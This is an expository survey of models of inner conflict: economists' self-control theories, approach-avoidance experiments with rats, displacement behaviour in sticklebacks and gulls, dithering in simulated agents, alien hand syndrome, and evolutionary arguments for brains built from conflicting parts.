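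The guilty spender spends 20 units on the first day and 80 on the second. Her planner cares about both days equally, but it keeps the first day's spending low because guilt spoils it. An observer who assumed she had a single set of goals would wrongly conclude that she cares more about tomorrow than about today.

Shefrin and Thaler measure the loss from inner conflict as the gap between what a person could achieve if she were fully coherent and the best she can achieve as she is. They compare her to a bank. An owner who judges loan applicants partly by interviewing them may tell an equally skilled employee to rely on a written score, because the employee doesn't keep the profits and might be careless or dishonest. The bank gives up the extra accuracy of interviews but loses less through bad decisions.

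In the two-day example, guilt leaves the spender with about a fifth less than she could have had, while the rule takes nothing from her. But nothing unexpected happens in those two days. In real life, a rule that somebody else enforces may be expensive, and it is hard to write down every legitimate exception in advance. With either method, her problem is following her plan, not computing it. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) gave Thaler the economics prize, it said that self-control problems keep people from carrying out their best plans even if they can work those plans out.

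### A long-run self that pays for control

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) keeps the short-sighted doers and specifies the loss from restraining them. The model has a patient long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. Both enjoy the same things in the moment, but only the long-run self cares about later periods. Each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants, but it makes the period less enjoyable for both. The short-run self then does what it now wants.

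The long-run self can foresee how the short-run self will respond to any amount of control, so in effect it chooses the action and bears the cost of control. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria match the choices of a single decision maker who maximises enjoyment minus that cost. In the simplest version, the cost is a number γ times the difference in enjoyment between the most tempting option and the one chosen.

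Suppose γ is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a person can have 1 unit of enjoyment now or 2 tomorrow. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, minus a control cost of γ × 1 = 1 for turning down the immediate unit. That leaves 0.8, so she takes the 1 unit now. If both rewards are a day further away and she can make a binding choice today, her short-run self gives up nothing today, so the control cost is zero and she chooses the 2 units. An observer sees the familiar preference reversal, along with a willingness to make binding decisions early.

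The model also predicts that people's spending depends on where they keep their money. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who visits a bank and then a nightclub. She can't consume anything in the bank, so she withdraws exactly what she wants to spend that evening and later spends it all, without using any self-control. If she unexpectedly gets a little cash at the club, she spends that too, though she would have saved most of it if it had arrived in her bank account.

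This could explain a puzzle about risk. People often refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that anyone who would refuse this bet at every level of lifetime wealth up to $350,000 should also, with $340,000, refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670, which hardly anyone would do. In the nightclub model, a person judges small bets against the cash in her pocket and large ones against her savings. If her enjoyment of money is logarithmic and she would spend small winnings that night, she refuses the small bet whenever she is carrying less than $2,100, but can still sensibly accept the large one. Her choices look inconsistent only to an observer who assumes she judges all bets against the same sum.

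Fudenberg and Levine think the cost of control probably rises faster than the temptation does. They cite an experiment in which Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were in front of them, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. If memorising digits makes it harder to resist cake, then resisting a strong temptation might also make each further bit of resistance harder.

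Rising disutility from self-control can make choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a dieter has three options, and the disutility of self-control is the square of the enjoyment she gives up.

| | Immediate enjoyment | Overall value before control costs | Net value without ice cream on offer | Net value with ice cream on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
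| Frozen yogurt | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Ice cream | 3 | 0 | – | 0 |

She chooses broccoli when the only alternative is yogurt. When ice cream joins the menu, broccoli becomes too hard to stick to and she settles for yogurt. With a cost proportional to the enjoyment given up, she would choose broccoli both times. (Proportional costs also bring the model into line with Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, which starts from choices between menus.)

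Borah and Garg (2020), in *Torn between want and should*, get the same pattern without any costs. In their model, a "should-self" rules out the worst option and a "want-self" picks its favourite from the rest. If a dieter can have a small cola or none, the should-self rules out the cola and she goes without. If the menu also has a large cola, the should-self rules that out instead, and she orders the small one. An observer couldn't tell from her choices alone which process produced them.

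In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) identified a technical weakness in their own dual-self model. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend too much on how long a period is, and even adding periods in which nobody does anything can change them. The problem disappears if the short-run self looks ahead a little.

### Hot and Cold go shopping

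Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, separate the part of a person that allocates resources from the parts that want things. Ego divides a budget between Cold, which has sensible tastes, and Hot, which has a stronger taste for a temptation such as chocolate. Hot and Cold then spend their shares at the same time. Because they inhabit the same body, each enjoys whatever either buys. Ego cares only about how happy Hot and Cold are.

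Suppose the budget is £100. If Cold controlled all of it, it would spend £40 on chocolate and £60 on groceries. Hot would spend £70 on chocolate and £30 on groceries. If Ego gives Cold only £20, Cold spends it on groceries, and Hot spends the other £80 on £10 of groceries and £70 of chocolate. The result is exactly the basket Hot wanted, so Cold's share has no effect. Similarly, Cold gets its own ideal basket whenever its share is above £60.

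When Cold's share is between £30 and £60, Hot wants more chocolate than its whole share can buy, and Cold wants more groceries than its share can buy. So Hot buys only chocolate and Cold buys only groceries, although each would have bought some of both if it had controlled all the money.

Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always chooses a division in this middle range. A small move from Hot's ideal basket towards Cold's barely hurts Hot and noticeably helps Cold, and the reverse is also true. If Ego cares equally about both, and a unit of chocolate costs twice as much as a unit of groceries, Cold gets about £46 and Hot about £54.

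The result surprised Liu and colleagues, who had expected the sub-selves to moderate each other or have no effect. Viewed separately, the two shopping trips look like a binge and a fast, but the combined shopping is £54 of chocolate and £46 of groceries, which could easily be the choice of one person with moderate tastes. The conflict wastes nothing here, because no other way to spend the £100 would make both Hot and Cold happier. Extreme behaviour by the parts is therefore poor evidence that the whole is doing badly. The model is purely theoretical, and it becomes the ordinary theory of a unified consumer if Ego has its own preferences about the basket and can choose it directly.

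### Bargaining with later selves

None of these models satisfies the psychiatrist George Ainslie. He wants to explain how someone can face a temptation, be free to give in, and still refuse it. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), he argues that economists' models either remove the temptation before the moment of choice or add willpower as a separate force. He thinks the shape of the discount curve is enough to explain the refusal.

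Ainslie uses the curve value = amount/(1 + k × delay), where k measures impatience. As the last section showed, averaging many parts with different discount factors can produce the same shape, but Ainslie takes it as a basic fact about how people and animals respond to delay. If k is 1 and delays are in days, a reward of 60 now is worth more than 100 tomorrow, by 60 to 50. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the larger one is worth more, by about 8.3 to 5.5. The preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward is due.

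The players are one person's successive selves, each of which makes one choice before the next takes over. None can bind the others. Suppose the same choice comes up every two days, and today's self adds up the next four choices as if they were one.

| | Smaller reward (60) | Larger reward (100), a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today's choice | 60 | 50 |
| Choice in two days | 20 | 25 |
| Choice in four days | 12 | 16.7 |
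| Choice in six days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100.6 | 104.2 |

The larger rewards now win, by 104.2 to 100.6, even though today's self still prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow. With only three choices in the bundle, the larger rewards lose, by 91.7 to 92. Bundling works because a hyperbolic discount curve flattens out, so waiting looks worthwhile in every pair but the nearest. It can't help someone with a constant discount factor, because their preference is the same in every pair.

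But why should today's self treat four choices as one, when it makes only the first? It would do best by taking the 60 and leaving the waiting to the others. These are the values, from where today's self stands, of the four ways things could go:

| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's self waits | 104.2 | 90.6 |
| Today's self takes the 60 | 114.2 | 100.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing a defection with defections of their own. Later selves can't punish today's self, which will be gone by then, but they will remember what it did and take it as evidence of what they are likely to do. Today's self also cares about their rewards, though less than about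 its own, so it has a reason not to set a bad example. A personal rule such as "I always wait" is a kind of truce that lasts as long as each self believes its own choice will decide whether the others keep to it.

There are two equilibria. If everyone expects the others to take the 60, nobody has a reason to wait. But everybody waits if they all expect a single lapse to end the waiting, provided there are always at least three more choices to come.

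One lapse can move a person from the second equilibrium to the first. Today's self loses 10 by waiting (50 against 60), but gains about 13.6 from the three later selves' choices if her waiting makes them wait when they would otherwise have taken the 60. So waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that they will wait by more than 10/13.6, or about 74 percentage points. Someone with a perfect record might believe it will. After a lapse, she may think she has only a 60 percent chance of keeping it up even if she waits today. Waiting can't then raise the chance by more than 60 points, so she takes the 60, which confirms her doubts.

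An observer would see months of restraint collapse after one small indulgence, although the rewards had not changed. The rule is stronger when more depends on it. With ten choices at stake, waiting has to raise the chance by only about 35 percentage points. Schelling made a similar point about New Year's resolutions in a passage quoted in *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions*. When one fails, he wrote, "one's personal constitution is violated, confidence demoralized, and the whole year spoiled."

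### What the contest costs

In the table of four outcomes, today's self does best, at 114.2, by taking the 60 while the later selves keep waiting. It can hope for this if it finds a reason why today doesn't count, such as a birthday or a bad day at work. Ainslie thinks that people often give in to temptation because they have found such a loophole, and that the excitement is as much an effect of the excuse as a cause of it. Every self has the same incentive to look for excuses, so they tend to multiply until the rule has no force.

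The obvious defence is to allow no exceptions, which makes the rule rigid. A dieter who refuses cake at her daughter's wedding may know that one slice would do her no harm, but she refuses it to protect the rule. Many students turned down subsidised loans at 3 percent interest, even though they could have put the money in a savings account for a guaranteed profit. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that these students were following a rule against borrowing, which protected them from their own spending.

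Self-sabotage can occur when a part expects to lose control soon. Schelling describes a man on a strict diet for his heart who binges at midnight, eating as if his conscience might stop him at any moment. A part that will soon lose control has a reason to take as much as it can first, and the part that takes over the next morning has a reason to make the diet stricter. Schelling also describes a smoker who destroys his cigarettes and then goes out to buy more, so he pays for cigarettes he never smokes and then for their replacements.

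Defences that work can also leave a person worse off. Some people understate their dependents on tax forms so that the government will withhold too much of their pay, in effect lending it the money without interest until they get a refund in spring. Others buy cigarettes by the packet although cartons are much cheaper. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a law allowing shops to sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month could backfire, because people who normally buy single packets might stock up, and smoke more with the cigarettes in the house.

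In 1980, Schelling tried to estimate the total cost for smoking. He supposed that 30 million Americans would want a painless and reliable way to quit, and that they spent about $10 billion a year on cigarettes. Over the fifteen or twenty more years they might expect to smoke, that spending came to at least $100 billion in present value. He guessed that with better health included, a cure would be worth a sizeable fraction of a trillion dollars. He acknowledges that these figures are conjectures, and they measure the harm done when the part of the smoker that wants to quit loses, more than the harm done by the conflict itself.

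### Is one unusual discount curve enough?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires parts. The economist David Laibson proposed a discount curve in which immediate rewards keep their full value and all later ones are multiplied by an extra factor, β, on top of ordinary discounting. If β is 0.55 and ordinary discounting is negligible, an agent prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow, because the 100 is currently worth only 55 to it, but it prefers the 100 when both rewards are in the future. A single agent with this curve reverses its plans and pays for commitment devices.

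The sceptic is right that reversed plans and commitment devices can't show that an agent contains two parts that disagree at the same moment. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem shows that their two selves can be treated as one decision maker, and they note that Laibson's discount curve gives the same choices in their nightclub example when β equals 1/(1 + γ). Pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to spare them a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one, and few people would say that a pigeon has a separate part that plans.

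But the discount curve doesn't remove the conflict. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz pointed out that anyone whose discount curve isn't exponential can expect her preferences between future rewards to change as the rewards get closer. If she knows this, her choice on Monday has to allow for what she will want on Tuesday. She is then already in a game whose players are herself at different times, which is all that Ainslie's theory needs. The objection is therefore much stronger against the planner and dual-self models than against bargaining between successive selves.

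Shefrin and Thaler argue that a discount curve can't fully explain even a person's wish to bind himself. Suppose a man shopping at three in the afternoon would like fish for dinner, but knows that by dinner time he will prefer meat. The change in his preferences doesn't settle what he should buy. Most people would buy the meat. He has a reason to buy the fish only if he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one, and a discount curve contains no such judgement. A defender of the curve could reply that the man acts on what he wants at three. That is consistent, but it doesn't easily explain why people usually defer to their later tastes about dinner and resist their later tastes about cigarettes.

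Laibson's curve also doesn't fit some of the evidence well. It gives extra weight only to immediate rewards, so it predicts no reversal between two rewards that are both well in the future. Yet Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often didn't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. A true hyperbola allows for that. No discount curve alone can explain why adding ice cream to a menu should move someone from broccoli to yogurt, since none of the rewards or delays has changed. Laibson's curve can more easily account for the effect of memorising digits, because β could fall when the mind is busy, though Fudenberg and Levine find their own account more natural.

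Schelling doubted that discounting was the right explanation. It could explain why someone furiously scratches his hives only if his discount rate were about 100 percent an hour, or even a minute. A man who resolves in December to run three miles every morning may have forgotten how unpleasant running is, rather than being especially far-sighted.

Ainslie acknowledges that his account can't predict a person's choices from her incentives alone. The same rewards, dates and discount curve can lead to a lifetime of restraint or to none, depending on what she expects of herself. Fudenberg and Levine see it as an advantage of their model that it usually gives a single prediction.

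Researchers can use bundling to test Ainslie's idea. They offer people a series of choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, first one at a time and then all at once. If Ainslie is right, people should choose the larger rewards more often when they decide on the whole series together. Laibson's curve can also produce this result, so the result would support bargaining but wouldn't establish the shape of the curve. Ainslie considers this prediction his most important for practical self-control, and wrote in 2012 that researchers had studied it the least.

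## What does behaviour look like when neither side wins?

In the contests described so far, one side usually wins. The smoker lights up or he doesn't, and today's self either takes the 60 or waits. But when two impulses are active at once and about equally strong, the agent may stop halfway, go back and forth, or do something else that helps with neither.

### Stuck halfway to the food

The psychologist Neal Miller taught hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock when they reached it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, on later runs the rats tended to go part of the way and stop, and they stopped further from the food if the shock had been stronger.

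In 1944 Miller explained this with two gradients. The approach gradient is how an animal's tendency to approach a goal changes with distance, and the avoidance gradient is how its tendency to stay away changes. Both tendencies get stronger as the animal gets nearer, but avoidance rises more steeply. Hunger raises the whole approach gradient, and fear raises the whole avoidance gradient. At each point, the animal follows the stronger tendency.

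Suppose a rat is x centimetres from the food. Its approach tendency is 50 − 0.5x, and its avoidance tendency is 100 − 2x, or zero beyond 50 centimetres.

| Distance from food | Approach | Avoidance | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 10 | 0 | Goes forward |
| 40 cm | 30 | 20 | Goes forward |
| 33 cm | 33 | 33 | Hovers |
| 20 cm | 40 | 60 | Backs away |

The rat approaches when it is more than about 33 centimetres from the food and retreats when it is closer, so it hovers around that distance, which satisfies neither its hunger nor its fear. A rat that was only hungry would be eating, and one that was only frightened would stay at least 50 centimetres away, where it has nothing to fear.

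The rat hovers only if avoidance has the steeper gradient. If we swap the two formulas, the lines still cross at 33 centimetres, but a rat slightly nearer the food than that runs to it, and a rat slightly further away leaves.

The model also makes the strange prediction that calming the rat can leave it more afraid. If something lowers its avoidance by 20 at every distance, the rat moves closer and stops 20 centimetres from the food. Its avoidance tendency there is 40, compared with 33 where it used to stop. Making the rat hungrier has a similar effect. The rat reaches the food only when avoidance falls by 50 or more.

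In 1948 the psychologist Judson Brown measured the gradients separately. He trained one group of rats to run down an alley for food and another to avoid the place in the same alley where they had been shocked. Each rat wore a harness attached to a recording device, so Brown could stop it at a chosen point and measure in grams how hard it pulled. Both groups pulled harder when they were nearer the food or the place of the shock, but the pull away from the shock weakened faster with distance. Rats also pulled harder towards food if they had gone longer without it, and harder away from the shock if it had been stronger.

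Brown measured at only two distances, which is enough to compare the gradients' slopes but not to show their shapes. Somiya (1961), in *Adient Reaction Potential and Abient Reaction Potential*, measured at several distances, using ten guinea pigs for approach and fifteen for escape. Both tendencies weakened with distance along a curve, and the escape curve was steeper. The straight lines in the example are therefore a simplification, but any two curves that cross in the same way will produce hovering.

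In both experiments, each animal had only one reason to pull, so neither measured a conflict. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, put hungry mice in a chamber with food on a metal grid that gave continuous shocks. The floor next to the grid was safe. With a mild current of 0.12 milliamps, the mice repeatedly advanced to the border and retreated. With 0.7 milliamps, they mostly stayed away and rested. The two currents reduced eating by similar amounts, so recording only how much the mice ate wouldn't distinguish a balanced conflict from one in which fear was stronger.

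Experiments with mice suggest that the two tendencies interact in ways that Miller's model, which only subtracts one from the other, leaves out. Phua and colleagues identified brainstem cells that respond to pain and make mice less willing to work for food. When the researchers suppressed these cells, the mice ate more despite the mild shocks. They also ate more when there were no shocks.

### Is hovering always a conflict?

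An animal with only one goal might hover too. Fitch and Kvam (2026), in *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, asked people to steer a ship around a screen and either attack another ship, avoid it, or stay near it without colliding. People given the last instruction hover because they are trying to. Fitch and Kvam's model began with Miller's gradients, but it treats the crossing point as a preferred distance. A rat that liked to be 33 centimetres from food would move much like Miller's rat. Miller's gradients are useful because they also predict how that distance changes with hunger and shock.

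It can be hard even to tell what an animal is attracted to. In the neural network simulated in *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026), an attractive target and a repellent one can produce the same path if a bump of activity in the network is wider in one case than in the other.

*The Motivation of Behavior* (Brown, 1961) suggests testing for a blocked impulse by removing one side of the conflict. Suppose a cat has learned to approach a white square and, in another place, to avoid a black circle. When the circle appears beside the square, the cat stops short. If it goes to the square again once the circle is gone, the circle was probably blocking an impulse that was still there. If it doesn't, the result is unclear, because a weak impulse to approach may have died out in the meantime.

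An animal drawn to two attractive goals seldom hesitates for long, because each step towards one makes that goal more attractive. A conflict between two threats is harder to escape, because each step away from one brings the animal nearer to the other. The online textbook page *motivational conflicts* gives the example of an animal trapped between a fire and a river. It is likely to jump around, paw the ground and cry out until it plunges into the water.

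### Sticklebacks at the boundary

In the breeding season, a male stickleback attacks other males near his own nest but flees from them near theirs. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen showed this by putting two neighbouring males in glass tubes and moving both tubes from one territory to the other. In each place, the owner tried to attack through the glass and the visitor tried to escape. Somewhere between the nests, then, a male's urges to attack and to flee must balance, as hunger and fear do for the rat.

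When neither the urge to attack nor the urge to flee wins, animals often alternate between the two, darting at the rival and then retreating. Sometimes they combine parts of both in what ethologists call a compromise posture. A herring gull threatening its neighbour may point its bill down ready to strike while it draws back its neck and stands sideways, half prepared to leave. A gull may also redirect its attack, pecking violently at the ground or tearing up grass.

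One explanation of redirected attacks uses Miller's gradients with dissimilarity in place of distance. In the formulas above, x now measures how little a target resembles the feared rival. The rival itself, at x = 0, arouses too much fear for the gull to attack. The tendency to attack exceeds fear by the most at x = 50, so the gull is most likely to attack a target that somewhat resembles the rival. Miller used this reasoning to explain what psychoanalysts call displacement, in which people take out their anger on scapegoats.

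Ethologists use that word for something else. At the boundary, a male stickleback may suddenly point his head down and dig in the sand, as he does when starting a nest. Tinbergen called this a displacement activity, meaning one that seems to belong to neither of the conflicting impulses. When he kept males in a tank that was too small for their territories, they dug almost constantly and left the bottom covered in pits. Anyone who came across the pits later might have thought the fish were hopeless at building nests. (Selection may tolerate this waste because the fish needs both impulses the rest of the time.)

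To explain the digging, Tinbergen and the Dutch ethologist Adriaan Kortlandt first proposed that the blocked impulses build up energy, which overflows into some other activity. That might explain why displacement activities often look frantic, but not why an animal does one thing rather than another.

Later ethologists favoured disinhibition. An animal usually has several impulses at once, and the strongest suppresses the rest. When attack and flight are equally strong, they suppress each other, so a weaker impulse can take effect. If so, displacement activities should respond to their usual triggers. J. J. A. van Iersel and A. C. Bol found that terns torn between sitting on their eggs and fleeing preened more when rain had wet their feathers. Overflowing energy doesn't obviously explain this. The birds' response to rain is good evidence that the impulse to preen was already there, though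 overflow could still affect how vigorously they preened.

On another view, displacement activities serve a purpose. The ethologist Juan Delius suggested that preening might calm an overexcited bird, in which case the preening has a goal that the observer hasn't guessed.

Brown describes a similar disagreement about thwarted animals in the laboratory. Chimpanzees that get water by pushing a plunger push harder when someone turns the water off. Frustration may raise their general level of drive, so that they do everything more forcefully. Or they may have learned from other taps that a hard push works when a gentle one fails, in which case pushing harder is a sensible response to a tap that seems stuck.

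### Dithering between food and water

An animal can also do poorly if it alternates between the two impulses too often. Designers of artificial agents call this dithering, and they study it in the two-resource problem, where an agent has to satisfy two needs but can attend to only one at a time.

Khan and Cañamero (2022), in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, simulated agents that need energy and company. At every step, the program calculates how far each need is from being satisfied and multiplies that deficit by one plus the strength of any relevant stimulus. The agent then pursues the need with the higher score. For example, an agent with an energy deficit of 0.4 that sees food with a stimulus strength of 0.5 scores 0.6 for hunger. If its social deficit is 0.5 and no companion is in sight, it scores only 0.5 for company, so it eats even though its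 social deficit is larger.

Dithering can arise in a simpler, hypothetical robot that always pursues the larger of its two deficits, hunger and thirst, and ignores what it can see. Food and water are ten steps apart. Each step or mouthful adds 1 to both deficits, but a mouthful of food also takes 5 off hunger, and a mouthful of water takes 5 off thirst. The robot starts at the food with both deficits at 50.

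The robot eats once, which brings hunger to 46 and thirst to 51. Thirst is now greater, so it walks to the water and arrives with hunger at 56 and thirst at 61. After two drinks, hunger is 58 and thirst is 53, so it walks back. From then on it takes two mouthfuls per visit. Each round trip takes 24 steps, which adds 24 to both hunger and thirst, but the robot removes only 10 from each, so both rise by 14. It will die with food and water within reach, although it attends to its most urgent need at every step.

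The solution is to make the robot persist in what it is doing. If it leaves only when the other need is more than 20 points greater, it settles into taking ten mouthfuls per visit, a round trip lasts 40 steps, and each deficit falls by 10. But an observer who saw it still drinking when its hunger was 15 points greater than its thirst might think it had its priorities wrong.

Too much persistence is also dangerous. *Action Selection Properties in a Software Simulated Agent* describes a simulated animal that ignores irrelevant distractions once it has started something. But if a threatening blob comes close while it is drinking, it runs away before it has had enough, and looks for water again when it is safe.

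The risks an animal takes can depend on how great its need is. In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, a simulated animal could reach one energy source by crossing a dangerous area or by taking a longer, safer route. In two sets of twenty trials, it tended to take the longer route when its reserves were at 0.5 and the dangerous one when they were at 0.1. Its behaviour therefore looks timid in one set and reckless in the other, even though the animal and the place are the same.

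An agent that adds its conflicting impulses together, as if they were forces, can end up doing nothing. A robot pulled equally hard towards food on its left and water on its right would stand still. *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* adds attractions and repulsions in this way, but notes that following the sum is often not the best thing to do when motives contradict each other.

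### When one hand undoes the other's work

The corpus callosum is the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022) explains that each half receives sensory information mostly from the opposite side of the body, and that these fibres bring it together. Surgeons sometimes cut the bundle to treat severe epilepsy, and people who have had this surgery are called split-brain patients.

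In some patients with alien hand, the hands work against each other. *Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) reviews cases in which one hand put on clothes while the other took them off, or one turned a page while the other closed the book. One patient was driving safely with one hand when the other began to pull at the steering wheel. Patients generally find this upsetting, and many feel that the hand has a will of its own.

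Strokes and other injuries to the corpus callosum can cause the same problem. MS, a woman in *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum*, had bleeding in the brain at 48. In the following months, when she opened her wardrobe with one hand to choose clothes, the other would shut it. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* lists a fifteen-year-old girl whose left hand closed doors as she tried to open them.

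Such conflict is uncommon, and it usually passes. Mark cites one series in which three of fifteen split-brain patients had a persistent alien hand, and another in which five of 157 people with strokes in the corpus callosum had one at all. The three split-brain patients were unusual because they were left-handed and had some language in both halves of the brain. The trouble tends to begin days or weeks after a sudden injury and clear up within a year, although a few patients have it for much longer. MS had mostly recovered after two and a half years, but the trouble still came back occasionally under stress.

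The neuroscientist Roger Sperry thought that each half of a split-brain patient's brain had its own conscious experience. The conflict at the wardrobe would then be between two agents, only one of which can usually speak. Mark gives some evidence that fits this view, such as a patient who denied having seen something on his left while nodding that he had.

But Mark also suggests that the silent half may simply react on impulse to movements the other half starts, rather than weigh up what the patient needs. In several cases the left hand carried out an instruction meant for the right before the right could move. Such a reflex could explain why the left hand so often does the exact opposite of what the right is doing, which would be an odd coincidence if a second mind had its own plans. It explains less well the case of the man whose other hand unzipped his jacket while he was shaving.

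The argument over consciousness rests mainly on other evidence. In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could say where an object was anywhere in their field of view, or point to it with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness wasn't. Critics replied that each half of the brain has some control over the hand on its own side, and can pick up clues from what the other half makes the body do, so two minds could produce the same results. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in such a patient.

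Conflict between the hands doesn't seem to be a good measure of how divided a brain is. The conflict usually fades even though the cut is permanent. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, every patient with a complete cut showed signs of disconnection between the two halves, but a patient who had kept only the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum, showed none in any of the areas tested. MS had kept both her splenium and the front end of her corpus callosum, yet her hands still conflicted over the wardrobe.

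## Why would selection or learning build an agent that works against itself?

A male stickleback that digs pits at the edge of his territory uses energy he could have put into fighting, escaping or building a nest. Natural selection tends to remove such waste, because if two animals are alike except that one keeps undoing its own work, the other should leave more offspring. Conflict can also do harm without visible waste. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a model of a social network in which each member maximises its own utility, and their conflicting interests generally prevent them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility.

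Haig (2002) says in *Genomic Imprinting* that much of evolutionary biology uses "a fitness-maximizing computer" as its implicit metaphor for an organism. Such a computer would estimate how much each possible action would help its genes spread, then take the one with the highest score. It would have no reason to agonise over a decision or reverse it.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) argue that evolution didn't make people care only about offspring because a long evolutionary history has established that food is good, but only the individual knows where the food is. Selection can therefore build in a desire for food and leave the search to the individual. This explains why an agent would have several goals, but not why it would have parts that pull against each other, since a single agent can want food, water and children and weigh them all on one scale.

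### Limits on computation

An agent may work against itself because a brain with limited resources can't do any better. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) used a mathematical analysis of decision-making structures to show that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Such conflict can arise even if selection acts only on the whole system.

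An invented example, which isn't from their proof, shows how a limit could have this effect. Each day an animal finds food with a benefit of f, and getting it involves a danger with a harm of d. Both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal should go for the food whenever f is greater than d. One part of its brain measures the food and another measures the danger, but each part can only signal yes or no. The animal goes if both signal yes.

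Suppose the food part signals yes when f is above a, and the danger part signals yes when d is below b. The animal's average daily gain is the chance that both signal yes, multiplied by the average difference between food and danger on those days:

(1 − a) × b × [(1 + a)/2 − b/2]

The most the animal can gain with its two signals is about 0.148, when a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, even though the parts then disagree on four days out of nine. An animal that could compare the two numbers directly would gain 0.167, and one that used only its food detector would gain 0.125.

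An observer would find the animal's choices strange. It refuses food worth 0.9 when the danger is 0.7, but accepts food worth 0.4 when the danger is 0.6, and it will repeat these mistakes whenever the same situations come up. Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, show that such mistakes are normal for networks made of many simple components. For almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on complexity, the best network possible within the limit makes systematic mistakes, meaning repeatable ones that don't come from uncertainty or missing information.

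The animal's two parts can be described with equal accuracy as being in conflict or as both serving the whole animal, each making the best use of a crude signal. On the first description, the food part acts like an agent that wants to eat and counts every danger as a loss of 1/3, while the danger part acts like an agent that wants to stay safe and counts every meal as a gain of 2/3.

Spurrett (2016), in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, makes a similar point about the sense of temperature. Animals typically have separate receptors for heat and cold, but the animal has a single interest in staying within a certain range, so it would be a muddle to say that one set wants the body cold and the other wants it hot. For Spurrett, parts conflict only if they have incompatible preferences about what the whole does and some means of acting on them. *Metacognitive Control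 of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* is stricter, arguing that interests within a person can't have utility functions of their own. On that view, there is only one agent, with conflicting interests.

Describing the danger part as timid lets us correctly predict that the animal will refuse the meal worth 0.9. But it might also lead us to expect the danger part to hide food from the other part, as one of Schelling's selves might hide cigarettes, and nothing in the example suggests that it would. Livnat and Pippenger's result answers the original puzzle by showing that an optimal brain can have parts with opposing goals, so such parts needn't be a failure of selection. The result doesn't show how often real brains are like that.

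Limited resources can also make choices inconsistent without any conflict. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that people choose inconsistently because representing values precisely takes energy, and beyond some point the extra precision isn't worth the energy. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that limits would favour separate parts only when the best action depends on something the animal can't observe in advance, such as whether a rustle in the grass is a predator. The possible responses must also need very different computations, and the animal must lack the time to run one general-purpose process for all of them.

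### Spare parts

In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) consider damage to modules rather than limits on computation. They compare two ways of arranging three modules. In the unitary design, all three are connected and produce an action together. In the modular design, two advisers each recommend an action independently, and a supervisor carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own estimate of the right action. Harmful mutations gradually damage the modules, and occasionally a mutation reverses the damage.

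Every harmful mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design, but some have no effect in the modular design. If one adviser goes wrong, a correct supervisor chooses the other adviser's recommendation. If the supervisor goes wrong, behaviour doesn't change as long as both advisers recommend the right action.

Suppose each module has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. All three are right in about 73 percent of animals (0.9³), and only those animals behave correctly with the unitary design. With the modular design, the 24 percent that have exactly one faulty module also behave correctly, for a total of 97 percent. About 16 percent of all animals have one faulty adviser that disagrees with the other, but an observer couldn't tell them from animals with no fault.

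Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a modular population has a higher long-run growth rate than a unitary one, even if the modular design saves no energy. In their numerical example, 63 percent of the modular population ends up with internal conflict, while almost everyone behaves correctly. The conflict builds up because it does these agents no harm, though it doesn't help them either.

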